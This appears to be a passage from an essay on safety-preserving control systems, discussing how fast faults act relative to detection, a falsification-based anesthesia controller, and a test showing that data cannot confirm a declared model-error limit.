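"Fast" here has to mean fast compared with detection, because sorting mismatches by speed alone can put them in the wrong class. Without an autopilot, the boat from earlier drifted 46 metres on average before the alarm in a current of 0.1 metres per step, but only 9.2 metres in a current of 0.5. If the boat has 20 metres of free water on each side, the alarm typically comes too late in the weaker current, so the boat has to withstand that current without relying on detection. An autopilot that corrects small deviations can do that.

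*Reducing Conservatism in Model-Invariant Safety-Preserving Control of Propofol Anesthesia Using Falsification* (2018) describes a more cautious way to combine the two approaches. Its controller keeps the patient safe under every candidate model from the start. It then discards models that the measurements contradict, which allows it to be less cautious. If the data are missing or uninformative, it discards nothing and the patient remains safe. Safety therefore doesn't depend on timely detection, and a slow test only reduces performance. However, as with any set of models that only shrinks, this is safe only if the patient's response doesn't later change.

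The objection to dividing mismatches into classes is that it relies on assumptions about faults nobody has seen. To put a fault in the slow class, the designer has to know how fast it can act and how clearly it will show in the data. A fault can also change class, as when a slow leak weakens a support that then gives way suddenly.

Test data can't settle the matter, as an experiment by Huang and colleagues shows. Their software requires a declared limit on how sharply the model error can change between nearby states, and it checks whether any pair of measurements contradicts that limit. In one test, the actual value was almost 32 times the declared limit. No pair of measurements contradicted the limit, and with noise-free data the software certified a plan that led into an obstacle. Even when they halved the limit again, the check rejected it in only 9 of 140 conditions.

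The objection is correct, but it applies equally to the alternatives. A machine built to withstand everything also needs a limit on what "everything" includes, and the trilemma shows that data alone can't provide one. Physics often can, at least for speed. A motor's maximum torque and a pipe's maximum flow restrict how fast many faults can act, including faults nobody has imagined.

A fault is not guaranteed to be visible in time. If the sensors measure the whole state exactly, a hidden fault is harmless until the data contradict the model, but if sensors are noisy or missing, the fault may stay hidden until it is too late to act. Any fault that the designer can't show will be visible in time must be counted among those the machine has to withstand, however slowly it develops.
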